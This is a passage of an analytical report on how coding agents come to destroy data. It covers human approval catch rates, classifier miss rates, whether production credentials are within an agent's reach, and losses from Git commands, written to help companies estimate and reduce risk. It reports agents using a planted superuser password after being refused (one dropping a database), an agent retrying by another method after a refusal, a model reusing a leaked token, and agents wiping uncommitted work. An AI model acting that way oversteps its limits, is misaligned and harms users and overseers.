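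Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed in the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. But developers who worked on systems where failure could injure someone reported more approval without close review for six of the seven action types.

The 61 per cent includes developers who approve web requests without reading them closely but read every deletion, so it isn't a miss rate. Dividing their attention this way may be a sensible use of their time, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that many people do it. Of 107 practitioners who answered its questions on permissions, 77 per cent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. But only 48 per cent said they read requests carefully in general, while 34 per cent said they skimmed them, 21 per cent approved by default, and 34 per cent had become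 less careful over time. In interviews with 18 practitioners before the survey, one described having three hours to deliver some work and reading nothing the agent produced.

Attentive people can also miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often not the ones that would have exposed the defect, and they felt equally confident whether or not they had found it. Permission prompts can make this worse by showing a command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 31 in which an uninformative prompt contributed. One of those prompts showed only `python3 setup.py`, not what the script would do.

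### Experiments in which people caught more

Two smaller experiments found much higher catch rates.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 had to approve or block each of the agent's 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. They blocked those seven 60 per cent of the time. Some were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. When the agent asked to permanently delete an old work timesheet, 12 approved and 22 (65 per cent) blocked it.

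*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more detailed approval prompt helps people catch unsafe requests. Its 80 participants each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. A conventional prompt describes the action without revealing where the file came from. The most detailed prompt repeats the user's original instruction and states what the action would do given the earlier steps.

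| Experiment | Unsafe requests each person saw | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding session | 1 among many | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt stating the consequence | 6 of 12 | 76% |

With the better prompt, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people approved 86 per cent of the legitimate requests instead of 92. Much of the benefit may come from the extra facts rather than their arrangement, because a plain log with the same facts caught 68 per cent, and the difference between the log and the better prompt could be due to chance.

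The gap with Anthropic's results is probably due in large part to danger appearing more often in these tests. Someone who finds a problem in every second or third request learns to look for the next one. Their participants also only had to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish coding work. Everyday use of a coding agent is closer to Anthropic's study in both respects. A catch rate of 60 per cent is more plausible where a company sends a few high-stakes commands to someone whose job is to examine them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production, even in auto mode.

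Sending people fewer prompts isn't enough on its own. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 that went beyond the task. The participants approved 46 per cent of those seven. Claude Code also relies on a person's judgement in some sessions, because auto mode falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

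### The classifier's miss rate

The classifier's 11 per cent miss rate also depends on the commands in the test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

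Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested three coding agents on deliberately vague operations tasks, such as deleting old files without saying whose. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions that exceeded the intended scope (54 per cent), Qwen Code's approved 80 per cent and Codex's 93 per cent. Most of these actions broke rules that the request didn't state. When Yang and colleagues added the rules and resubmitted the same actions, the checkers approved between 8 and 26 per cent of them.

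A human reviewer has an advantage when a request is vague, because the person who wrote it usually knows what they meant. Yang and colleagues didn't test people, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

### The pass-through factor

The share of attempted destructive actions that get past these checks is a weighted average:

F = b × 1 + m × 0.864 + a × 0.11

In this formula, b is the share of attempts that nothing checks, m is now the share that a person decides, and a is the share that the classifier decides, and together they add up to 1. Commands that a saved rule allows count towards b, even in manual mode. The next table applies the formula to five mixes of b, m and a. It first uses Anthropic's figures, then changes the human catch rate to 60 per cent, and then also changes the classifier's miss rate to 54 per cent, its rate on the vague tasks.

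| Mix of attempts | People catch 13.6%, classifier misses 11% | People catch 60%, classifier misses 11% | People catch 60%, classifier misses 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bypass | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% bypass, 75% manual | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| All manual | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 25% bypass, 75% auto | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| All auto | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

With Anthropic's figures, a company that bans bypass mode and moves the remaining quarter of its attempts to manual approval lowers F only from 0.90 to 0.86. If its reviewers catch 60 per cent, the same ban lowers F from 0.55 to 0.40, a cut of more than a quarter. In the last column, manual approval is safer than auto mode, but that column combines results from unrelated experiments, so it shows only that this could be true for some kinds of work.

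For the hypothetical company that expected 0.4 permanent losses a year in bypass mode, switching entirely to manual approval would reduce that to 0.35 with Anthropic's catch rate and 0.16 with the higher one. The human catch rate matters much less where few commands reach a person. At the company with 400 deletion commands a month, 52.5 per cent went unchecked, the classifier judged 37.5 per cent and a person judged 10 per cent. Its F is 0.65 with Anthropic's catch rate and 0.61 with the higher one.

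The formula assumes that a refusal ends the attempt, but agents often try another way. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued using a different method. If a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of destructive requests sees the same deletion in three forms and judges each independently, the chance of approving at least one is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. An analyst should therefore count each retry as a separate attempt in the event rate, or use a higher pass-through factor for the whole series.

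A company without its own measurement should use 0.864 for routine prompts, or round it to 1, since the difference is far smaller than the other uncertainties in the estimate. To justify a figure such as 0.4, it could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in its developers' sessions, as Anthropic did. It would need a fair number of them, because if reviewers caught 10 out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate would still run from about 30 to 70 per cent.

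## Whether production credentials are within the agent's reach

A deletion command that gets past every check still leaves production untouched unless it carries a credential that the live system accepts. The harm formula therefore needs the share of attempted destructive actions that happen while the agent has such a credential within reach. Reach is a chain of four links:

- Location: the credential is somewhere the agent can read it or use it.
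- Validity: the system it belongs to still accepts it.
- Scope: it permits the deletion of production data.
- Network: a request from the agent can get through to that system.

For a single credential, the probability is:

P(reach) = P(location) × P(validity | location) × P(scope | location and validity) × P(network | the other three)

The same credential has to satisfy all four links. An agent with an expired administrator password and a working read-only one can't delete anything, even though each link holds for at least one of the two. The token at PocketOS satisfied all four, although the company had created it only to manage web domains.

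An agent can sometimes use a credential without reading it. Huang (2026), in *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*, describes a terminal session that kept running on a remote machine. Whenever Huang connected to that machine with the code editor VS Code, it forwarded Huang's GitHub login, and the session regained access to it. No password was stored in a file for a scanner to find, and a scan run while Huang was disconnected would have found nothing. Huang warns that other tools, including cloud command-line programs, forward logins the same way.

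An agent that has found a key may still be unable to use it if it can't reach the vendor's service over the network. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a test of coding agents in which the test software left four vendors' API keys in every agent's environment. In one run the agent printed all four, but its container could contact only one vendor and a mock service, so at most one of those keys would have worked from inside the container.

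### Places where credentials collect

An agent running on a developer's own laptop has the same permissions as the developer, as *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) points out. Any credential the developer can use without typing a password may therefore be within the agent's reach.

| Place | What the agent may find there | What a quick scan may miss |
|---|---|---|
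| Environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts | API keys and database passwords | Variables that exist only in the agent's own process |
| Dotfiles, the hidden settings files in a home or project folder | Passwords, and old commands that contain them | Copies in caches and build output |
| Cloud command-line logins | Permission to act as the developer | Logins that appear and expire during the day |
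| Tool-server settings | Keys and full database addresses with passwords | Keys that the server holds and uses for the agent |
| Repositories | Passwords written into code | Passwords that survive only in old versions |
| Build runners, the machines that test and deploy code | Deployment keys | Keys that exist only while a job runs |
| Stored database sessions | Saved passwords and open connections | Further passwords inside the database's own tables |

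Common software practices can leave credentials within an agent's reach. Many agent frameworks guide developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. Of these servers, 88 per cent needed credentials and 53 per cent relied on fixed keys or tokens. Only 8.5 per cent used OAuth, which lets a program obtain limited access that the owner can withdraw. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes MCP software that keeps keys in plain text at predictable locations.

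Private code is more likely than public code to contain secrets, the industry's word for passwords, keys and tokens. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report from a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reports that 32.2 per cent of internal repositories contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6 per cent of public ones. About 28 per cent of the incidents GitGuardian recorded began entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. An agent connected to an organisation's chat can search those messages too.

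Some secrets appear only while an agent is working. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) analysed 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code. It traced 73.5 per cent of the vulnerabilities it found to debugging messages, which can expose secrets because agent frameworks feed a program's printed output back to the model. A repository scan can't find output that nobody saves, a gap that *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) also identifies.

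### An audit that changes nothing

The audit follows the chain, and nobody should need to delete anything to complete it.

1. Start the scan exactly as an agent session starts, with the same user account, container and launch settings. An administrator's scan would include files the agent can't open and omit variables that only the agent receives. Try every tool the agent has. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code hid a build runner's secrets from one tool but left them readable through another, a flaw that Anthropic has since fixed.
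2. List every credential, including logins that work without a visible password. Store a fingerprint of each one and never the secret itself, or the audit will create a file of production passwords for the next agent to find.
3. Test validity with a request that only reads, such as asking a service which account the credential belongs to. Send the request from inside the agent's environment and again from a machine with full network access. If it works only from the second machine, the network is what stops the agent.
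4. Ask the system what the credential permits. In Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers, `kubectl auth can-i delete` answers without deleting. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has functions that report whether a user may delete rows, and its catalogue shows who owns each table and can therefore drop it. Where a service offers no such query, create the same type of token for an empty test account and try a deletion there.
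5. Look for indirect routes. A credential that can grant permissions or start a deployment may be able to delete data in two steps.
6. Match each account and address to a list of production systems. The label "staging" proves little, given that the preview and live versions of SaaStr's app shared one database.
7. Record whether the session had at least one deletion-capable production credential, and repeat the check at each deletion command.

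Some credentials are hard to test. GitGuardian reports that 46 per cent of critical leaked secrets have no automatic validity check, often because they are plain passwords with nothing to show which system they open. An analyst can calculate the share twice, first treating the untested credentials as harmless and then as able to delete production, and report both figures.

The results for an invented company with 500 sessions might look like this. Each row counts the sessions in which a single credential satisfies that row and all the rows above it.

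| The session had at least one credential that | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| the agent could read or use | 460 | 92% |
| was still valid | 380 | 76% |
| could delete production data | 90 | 18% |
| worked over the agent's network connection | 60 | 12% |

The factor in the harm formula is 12 per cent if attempted deletions are spread evenly over sessions. Otherwise, the analyst should use the share found by the checks made at each deletion command.

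The 12 per cent is also less precise than it would be with 500 independent sessions, because sessions on one laptop share the same credentials. If the 500 sessions came from 25 developers with 20 sessions each, and three of those developers accounted for all 60 sessions counted in the 12 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be roughly 4 to 30 per cent rather than 9 to 15. Scanning more developers would narrow the interval much more than scanning the same ones again.

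Analysts should not estimate the share of sessions with a dangerous credential from the share of credentials that are dangerous, because the result depends on how those credentials are distributed. Suppose 2 per cent of credentials satisfy all four links and every session has ten credentials. If the dangerous ones are scattered at random, 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent, of sessions contain at least one. If the same number are concentrated on a few administrators' machines, the share could be as low as 2 per cent.

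### What the published counts measure

Several large scans of exposed credentials exist, but none of them measures sessions.

| Finding | Out of what | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 2,117 secrets confirmed valid (8.8%) | 24,008 unique secrets in MCP settings files on public GitHub in 2025 | What the valid ones permitted |
| 14% were PostgreSQL connection strings | Either all 24,008 or only the 2,117 | Whether the databases were in production |
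| At least 3,760 secrets still valid (11%) | 33,185 unique secrets on 6,943 compromised machines | How many machines held a valid one |
| 318 repositories with a credential pattern (3.18%) | 10,008 public repositories | Whether any of the credentials worked |

The PostgreSQL figure looks the most relevant to a deleted database, since a connection string contains the address, username and password that a program needs to log in. GitGuardian's text describes the 14 per cent as a share of all secrets leaked in MCP files, which would be about 3,400 strings, but the chart beside it covers only valid, unique secrets, which would be about 300. Neither count shows how many of the strings are for accounts with permission to delete anything.

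The 6,943 machines come from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that hid malicious code in packages on npm, the main library of shared JavaScript code. The malware searched each machine that installed a package and collected the secrets it found, which GitGuardian later analysed. GitGuardian's analysis is the closest published evidence on what an agent could find locally, because the malware searched many of the places an agent could. But build runners made up 59 per cent of the machines, so the figures don't describe a typical laptop. The malware didn't look in agents' memory folders or editor caches, and some owners had probably cancelled their keys before GitGuardian tested them, so both the number of secrets and the share still valid are probably too low.

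The number of secrets per machine is harder to interpret. GitGuardian's web page gives the share of machines with more than ten secrets as 44 per cent, which matches the counts in its chart, but the full report gives about 30 per cent. The chart's counts also imply at least 125,000 secrets across all the machines, nearly four times the 33,185 unique ones, so the chart must include repeated copies or secrets that many machines shared. GitGuardian found each live secret in about eight places on the same machine, so a machine with "more than ten secrets" might hold only two different ones. More than a quarter of the valid secrets were GitHub tokens, which can be dangerous but don't give direct access to a database.

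*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* reports credential patterns in 318 of 10,008 repositories, or 3.18 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2.85 to 3.54). This is not the share of agent settings that contain a credential, because the scan also covered GitHub Actions workflows, which are instructions for build runners. Only 846 of the repositories had agent settings, and the share of those with a credential pattern could be between zero and 38 per cent, depending on where the 318 matches were. The scanner only compared text with 13 patterns, so it could have flagged dummy keys and missed ordinary passwords.

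*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that a vendor's count of leaked secrets is not a census, because it depends on what the vendor's detectors recognise and how they treat duplicates. For this estimate, such a count also misses the passwords that careful developers keep out of repositories by putting them in a local file that git ignores. An agent on the same machine can read that file, so a company with no leaks on GitHub could still have a live production password within reach of every session.

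An analyst also cannot apply a validity rate measured in one place to another. GitGuardian found that 32 per cent of data-storage credentials in container images, the packaged copies of software that companies run on their servers, still worked, compared with 4 per cent in the code repositories it also examined. Both sets came from private systems that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet. GitGuardian's explanation is that credentials closer to production, which are the ones that matter here, are more likely to still work.

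### Reachable, found and used

A credential can be within an agent's reach for months without the agent noticing it, and an agent that notices one may not use it. Kaya and colleagues measured these steps separately in a database experiment in October 2026. They gave agents a restricted database account and planted the username and password for a superuser account, which has full powers, in a table the restricted account could read. Every agent in these trials could therefore reach the credential.

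| | All trials with a restricted account | Task built to test this |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 4,032 | 288 |
| Agent queried the table | 384 | 3 |
| Agent saw the password | 106 | 0 |
| Agent used it | 24 | 0 |

In the task built to test this, the user asked the agent to remove a table that its account couldn't delete. The agents never found the password, so the zero result isn't evidence of whether they would have used it. In 127 of the 288 trials, though, the agent tried to gain more access by logging in under administrator names it had guessed, and the database refused every time.

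The 24 uses all came from other tasks, and 23 of them followed a refusal. In 18, the user had asked for a change to a table's structure that the restricted account couldn't make. After the refusal, the agent looked through the tables, found the password and made the change as superuser. Most of the uses therefore completed the user's request in a way nobody had authorised. Two uses ended in permanent loss, one of them after the agent dropped an entire database.

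Agents used the password in 0.6 per cent of all trials, and in 23 per cent of the trials in which they saw it. Kaya and colleagues found these uses in an analysis they added after their planned test. The rates varied by model. Qwen3.5-9B accounted for 20 of the 24 uses, while Granite-4.1-8B never saw the password. The four models had 8 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial agents. A more capable model might search more thoroughly, or it might be more reluctant to use what it found.

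Larger models sometimes use credentials that nobody gave them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view, and Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, covers similar disclosures. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks for which a less powerful tool was enough. Many switched to more powerful tools after a setback, although Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 chose an unnecessarily powerful tool less than 10 per cent of the time. These reports suggest that the database result isn't limited to small models, but they don't give a rate for large ones.

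How a credential is presented can matter more than whether the agent sees it. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a shared memory that mixed logins from many users. The memory brought up another user's credential for 84.7 per cent of the apps a task required, yet the agents rarely acted on it. When the memory lacked the user's own login and presented a single login belonging to someone else as the user's own, seven agents used it in 80 to 94 per cent of runs. Adding the owner's name to each entry cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1, a difference that a scan for exposed credentials would have missed.

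In the harm formula, the gap between reachable and used matters for some credentials and not for others. If a developer has logged in to a cloud provider's command-line program, any deletion command the agent runs there picks up the login automatically. A password in an unrelated file does nothing until the agent finds it and decides to use it. When a company counts attempts whether or not they carried a production credential, the factor is:

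credential factor = A + S × u

Here A is the share of attempts in which the command picks up a production credential automatically, S is the share in which the only such credential is a stray one, and u is the probability that the agent finds and uses the stray one. Suppose A is 5 per cent and S is 20 per cent. The 18 uses in the 288 structure-change trials suggest a u of about 0.06, which gives a factor of 0.06. Setting u to 1 raises the factor to 0.25. The lower factor relies on trials of small models in a synthetic shop database, so a company without its own measurement should use 0.25 and check whether 0.06 would change its decision.

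A company can measure u by planting a fake superuser password that sets off an alarm when anyone tries it. It should place the password where real ones tend to collect and include tasks that the agent's own account can't complete. Otherwise the company may get another zero that doesn't show what the agent would do with a password it had found.

### Short-lived, narrow and separately held credentials

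Short-lived credentials reduce the chance that a credential within the agent's reach is valid. Without an expiry date, a leaked key can work for years. Of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, 64 per cent still worked in January 2026. Suppose a developer needs production access twice in a 40-hour week and each time receives a token that expires after an hour. A token is then valid for 5 per cent of working time. But if half of all attempts happen in those two hours, because that is when the developer is changing production, the probability that a token is valid during an attempt is 0.5, not 0.05. Expiry also gives little protection if the agent can request a new token without involving a person.

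Narrow credentials limit the scope of a destructive action. GitHub's agent workflows reject one broad type of user token because it can't be limited to what an automated job needs, and ask for a token with specific permissions instead. An account described as narrow still needs testing, since the database vendors' own restricted accounts usually let an agent delete rows. Narrowing the account also means that more of the agent's requests are refused, and the agents in the database experiment looked for another way in when that happened. Restricting the account therefore gives the agent a reason to look for other credentials, such as an administrator's password that the company has left in a nearby file.

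Storing credentials separately from an agent limits where it can find them. In Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*, a guide to its hosted agents, the agent's definition contains the address of GitHub's tool server but no token. A broker, a program that holds the token and adds it to approved requests, goes further by keeping the token out of the agent's environment. The agent can't print the token, copy it into a file or use it for another service. But it can still send requests through the broker, so if the broker forwards deletion requests, the audit should count the credential as reachable. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* lists such brokers as an open research direction, so a company should test its own broker before counting it as protection.

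An agent with its own account also doesn't inherit all of its user's permissions. Anthropic gives its workplace agent in Slack a separate service account in each connected tool, but in direct messages the agent uses the user's account and connections. The agent's reach can therefore differ between channels and direct messages, so the two belong in separate deployment classes.

A company can use its audit to predict the effect of any of these changes before making it. Suppose that in the 60 risky sessions above, 35 had an administrator's cloud login, 20 had a password in a settings file and 15 had a key in an MCP file. These add up to 70 because 10 of the sessions with the cloud login also had one of the other credentials. Replacing the cloud login with a read-only one would therefore make only 25 sessions safe, and the share of sessions with production in reach would fall from 12 to 7 per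 cent.

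## Work that version control does not hold

An agent can destroy files on a developer's laptop without the credential it would need to delete a production database. The credential factor for such an attempt is therefore 1, and the outcome depends mainly on whether another copy of the files exists. For program code, that copy is usually in a version control system, most often Git, which records successive versions of a folder so that people can go back to an earlier one. Git holds only what somebody has recorded in it, so a single command can wipe out hours of work done since the last recorded version.

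### How Git records work

A repository is a folder that Git manages. The files that people edit there make up the working tree, and the recorded versions sit in a hidden subfolder named `.git`. To record a version, a developer runs `git add`, which copies chosen changes into a staging area, and then `git commit`, which saves everything staged as a snapshot called a commit. Commits stay on the developer's machine until someone pushes them to a remote, a copy of the repository on another computer, often GitHub's.

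Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* divides the files in a working tree into tracked and untracked. Tracked files were in the last commit or have been staged since. Untracked files are all the others, including new files that nobody has added yet, and Git leaves them out of its commits. Developers can also list files for Git to ignore, such as logs and build output. In practice these lists often include local databases, password files and large data sets, some of which nobody could recreate.

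Suppose a developer commits at 9 am, then rewrites `billing.py` and creates `notes.md` without committing again. At 11 am the repository still holds the 9 am version of `billing.py` and no copy of `notes.md`. According to Git's *Undoing Things*, people can almost always recover work they have committed, but anything they lose without committing is "likely never to be seen again".

### What each command destroys

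The table covers the commands that most often destroy files in a repository. In the table, the reflog is Git's local record of which commits each branch (a line of development) has pointed to. People can use it to find commits that a branch no longer includes. A stash is a set of uncommitted changes put aside for later.

| Command | What it destroys | What Git can still recover | Other places to look |
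|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf` on a project folder | The files, and every local commit if `.git` is inside the folder | Committed files, if `.git` survives | The remote, for pushed commits; editor history |
| `git checkout` or `git restore` on a file | Edits that nobody had staged or committed | The last staged or committed version | Editor history; sometimes an agent's checkpoint |
| `git reset --hard` | Uncommitted changes to tracked files, and sometimes untracked files | Commits dropped from the branch, through the reflog; staged changes, with effort | Editor history; sometimes an agent's checkpoint |
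| `git clean -fd` | Untracked files and folders, plus ignored ones if the command includes `-x` | Usually nothing | Editor history; sometimes an agent's checkpoint |
| `git stash drop` | One stash | Often the whole stash, for a limited time | Editor history |
| Forced push | Commits on the remote that the new version of the branch lacks | The lost commits, from any machine that already had them | Colleagues' copies of the repository |

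Staging a file can save it even if nobody commits it. In The Universe of Discourse's *How to recover lost files added to Git but not committed* (2016), a programmer describes staging a finished project and then running `git reset --hard` by mistake. The files were recoverable because `git add` had already put their contents in the repository. If they had been only in the working tree, the programmer would have had to start again. Git's manual describes a safer option, `git reset --keep`, which stops if it would overwrite a file that has local changes.

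Lost work can also be recovered only for a limited time. By default, Git keeps reflog entries for 90 days, or for a shorter period if the commits are no longer part of the branch. It keeps loose data that nothing refers to, such as the contents of a dropped stash, for two weeks. The normal commands can't bring back a dropped stash. Git's manual gives a search that may find it, but someone who notices the loss a month later may find nothing.

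An agent may be able to alter a backup kept in the repository it is working on. *How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes a developer who had Claude Code rewrite a repository's history and then found that only 7 of about 32 commits remained. The rewrite had also changed the backup branch, and the developer had never pushed the code to GitHub. The developer eventually recovered the code and accepted much of the blame. Pushing the code beforehand would have put a copy on another machine, although an agent with permission to force-push could have overwritten that copy too.

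### What agent checkpoints and editor history leave out

Many coding agents save checkpoints that let the user return files to an earlier point in the session. The next table draws on documentation from Anthropic, GitHub, Cursor and Kiro (Amazon's coding tool), and on *Checkpointing*, which covers Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI.

| Tool | What a checkpoint saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
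| Claude Code | Files that Claude changes with its editing tools | Changes made by shell commands, most edits by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts), and most edits made outside the session |
| Copilot CLI | Files that Copilot changes | Files over 10 MB, and any turn that changes more than 500 files |
| Gemini CLI | The whole project, before an editing tool changes a file | Everything, unless the user has turned checkpoints on |
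| Cursor | The agent's changes | The user's own edits |
| Kiro | The agent's changes | Changes made by shell commands, by MCP tools or by the user |

The gap for shell commands matters most because every command in the earlier table is a shell command. Claude Code's rewind feature can't undo an `rm` or `git restore` that Claude Code runs. A checkpoint may still contain an older version of a file that Claude edited earlier in the session, but it normally has no copy of a file that only the user had worked on. An analyst should therefore not count Claude Code's and Kiro's checkpoints as protection against these commands.

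Checkpoints also expire. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Kiro's command-line version deletes its checkpoints when the session ends. Codex used to offer an experimental undo feature based on a snapshot of each turn, but OpenAI removed it from the documentation in a change titled *chore: drop undo from the docs*.

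Rewinding can itself destroy work. If a user edits a file by hand after Kiro has saved a snapshot of it, going back to that snapshot discards the user's edits. GitHub's page on Copilot CLI contradicts itself. The main text says that rewinding leaves the user's later edits alone, but a warning says that it reverts every change since the snapshot and deletes new files. The warning also appears in GitHub's older instructions, written when the feature worked only in Git repositories, so it is probably a leftover. A company should test the feature on a folder of unimportant files before relying on it.

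Code editors keep their own history of saved versions, separate from version control, and it covers a person's work better than an agent's. In the forum thread *Agent file edits do not create a Timeline/Local History entry*, a Cursor user reported that edits accepted from the agent were missing from the history until the user pressed Ctrl+S. A reply explained that the history depends on the editor's save events, which some agent edits bypass. *Local History*, a JetBrains help page for the code editor GoLand, says the history can restore deleted files even in a project with no version control, but it has time and size limits, and installing a new version of the editor clears it.

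### Reported losses

Users have reported losing work to most of these commands. *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* (2026) counts three reports on Claude Code's issue tracker between 25 April and 8 May 2026, from people using different versions and operating systems. cc-safe-setup's *Prevent Claude Code git reset --hard Disasters* cites another report, in which manual edits to more than 30 files were lost. cc-safe-setup is a free tool for blocking such commands, so its makers have a reason to collect alarming examples.

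A reply in *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox* confirmed that Cursor's agent had discarded the user's uncommitted changes and called this a known issue. It suggested committing or stashing changes before giving the agent any task that involves Git. The sandbox did not prevent the loss because the agent needs to be able to change the project's files, and `git restore` changes those files.

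Some reports of lost work turn out to be less serious than they first seem, or to have a cause other than the agent. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Razumovskiy described a session of about two and a half hours in which changes to more than 25 files vanished from the working tree. According to the reply, the changes should still be in the stash, and the cause was an internal operation in the editor rather than the agent. An analyst who counted every such post as permanent loss caused by an agent would be wrong about this one on both points.

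Anthropic's auto mode now blocks `git reset --hard`, `git clean -fd` and similar commands unless the user asked to discard work. The classifier receives the output of `git status` before it evaluates a command that could discard work.

Like the incident catalogues, these reports can't show how often work was uncommitted when an agent ran a destructive command. Without a measurement, a defensible range for that share, judging from how people work, is 0.5 to 1. The working tree is clean only between a commit and the next edit, which is a small part of most coding sessions. People and agents also tend to run `git reset --hard` because they have changes to discard, so uncommitted work should be more likely at that moment than at a random one. The low end of the range allows for teams that commit after every task.

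### Measuring what is at risk

The share of commands that find something uncommitted is less informative than it looks, because the changes may be nothing more than the agent's own failed attempt, which everyone is happy to lose. A company needs to know how much work was at risk and whose it was. It can record this with a hook that runs at the start of each session and again before each destructive command:

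1. **Save the output of `git status` at the start.** Files that already have uncommitted changes probably contain the user's own work, or results from an earlier session that the user wanted to keep.
2. **Save it again before each destructive command.** The difference between the two lists shows roughly what has changed during the session, though the user may have been editing too.
3. **Count changed and untracked files separately.** In the short version, `git status -s`, two question marks indicate an untracked file. Git normally shows a new folder as a single line however many files it contains, so add `--untracked-files=all`. Add `--ignored` to include ignored files.
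4. **Record the time since the last commit, if there are uncommitted changes.** On Monday morning the last commit may be three days old, but a clean working tree has nothing to lose.
5. **Record the time since the last push, and the number of commits that the remote lacks.** A command that deletes `.git` destroys those commits too.

The hook should save file names and counts, not the files' contents, which may include passwords. It should run before the permission check so that it also logs refused attempts.

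### The expected age of uncommitted work

A company that hasn't set up a hook can still estimate its exposure from the times of past commits, which Git stores. A random moment falls on average halfway through an interval between commits, but it is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one, so half the average interval is usually too low an estimate.

Let L be the length of an interval between commits, and E[L] its average. The probability that a random moment falls in an interval of length l is proportional both to how common such intervals are and to how long they last:

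P(the moment falls in an interval of length l) = l × P(L = l) / E[L]

Within that interval, the time since the last commit is l/2 on average. Multiplying the two and adding up over all lengths gives:

expected age = E[L²] / (2E[L])

Suppose a developer makes ten commits in an eight-hour day, nine after intervals of 20 minutes and one after an interval of 300 minutes. At a random moment in that day, the average time since the last commit is the average squared interval divided by twice the average interval. The average squared interval is (9 × 20² + 300²) / 10, or 9,360, and the average interval is 48 minutes, so the result is 9,360 / 96, or 97.5 minutes. Halving the average interval would give only 24 minutes.

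| Intervals | Share of the day | Average age within them | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of 20 minutes | 37.5% | 10 minutes | 3.75 minutes |
| One of 300 minutes | 62.5% | 150 minutes | 93.75 minutes |
| Whole day | 100% | | 97.5 minutes |

The long interval accounts for nearly all of the exposure. One extra commit halfway through it would cut the expected age to about 51 minutes, while nine extra commits, one halfway through each short interval, would cut it only to about 96 minutes. A reminder after an hour without a commit would therefore help more than a general instruction to commit more often.

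The harm formula uses a probability rather than an average age, so the company must first decide how large a loss counts as harm. If it counts only losses of more than an hour of work, the developer is exposed only after the first 60 minutes of the long interval. That is 240 of the 480 minutes in the working day, so the conditional modifier is 0.5, provided no other copy exists. If the developer committed every 20 minutes all day, the modifier would be zero.

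The same formula gives the expected time since the last push, which is 240 minutes if the developer pushes only at the end of the day. `git reset --hard` puts the work since the last commit at risk, an average of 97.5 minutes, while `rm -rf` on the whole repository risks everything since the last push, an average of 240 minutes. Neither figure covers ignored files, which may be months old and have never been committed.

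The calculation assumes that destructive commands arrive at random, but they may not. An agent that resets the working tree when it gets stuck probably does so during long, difficult stretches of work. If every attempt came at a random point in the 300-minute interval, the expected age would be 150 minutes. If the agent tidied up just before each commit, it would be 48 minutes. The analyst can check which is closer in the hook's records, and should use those records in place of the formula once there are enough.

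### Agents produce uncommitted work faster

Minutes are a poor measure of lost work when an agent writes the code. If an agent works five times as fast as a developer, the developer would need about eight hours to write what the agent produces in 97.5 minutes. Razumovskiy's session changed a file roughly every six minutes. Several agents working in separate folders can each build up uncommitted changes, which adds to the total work at risk.

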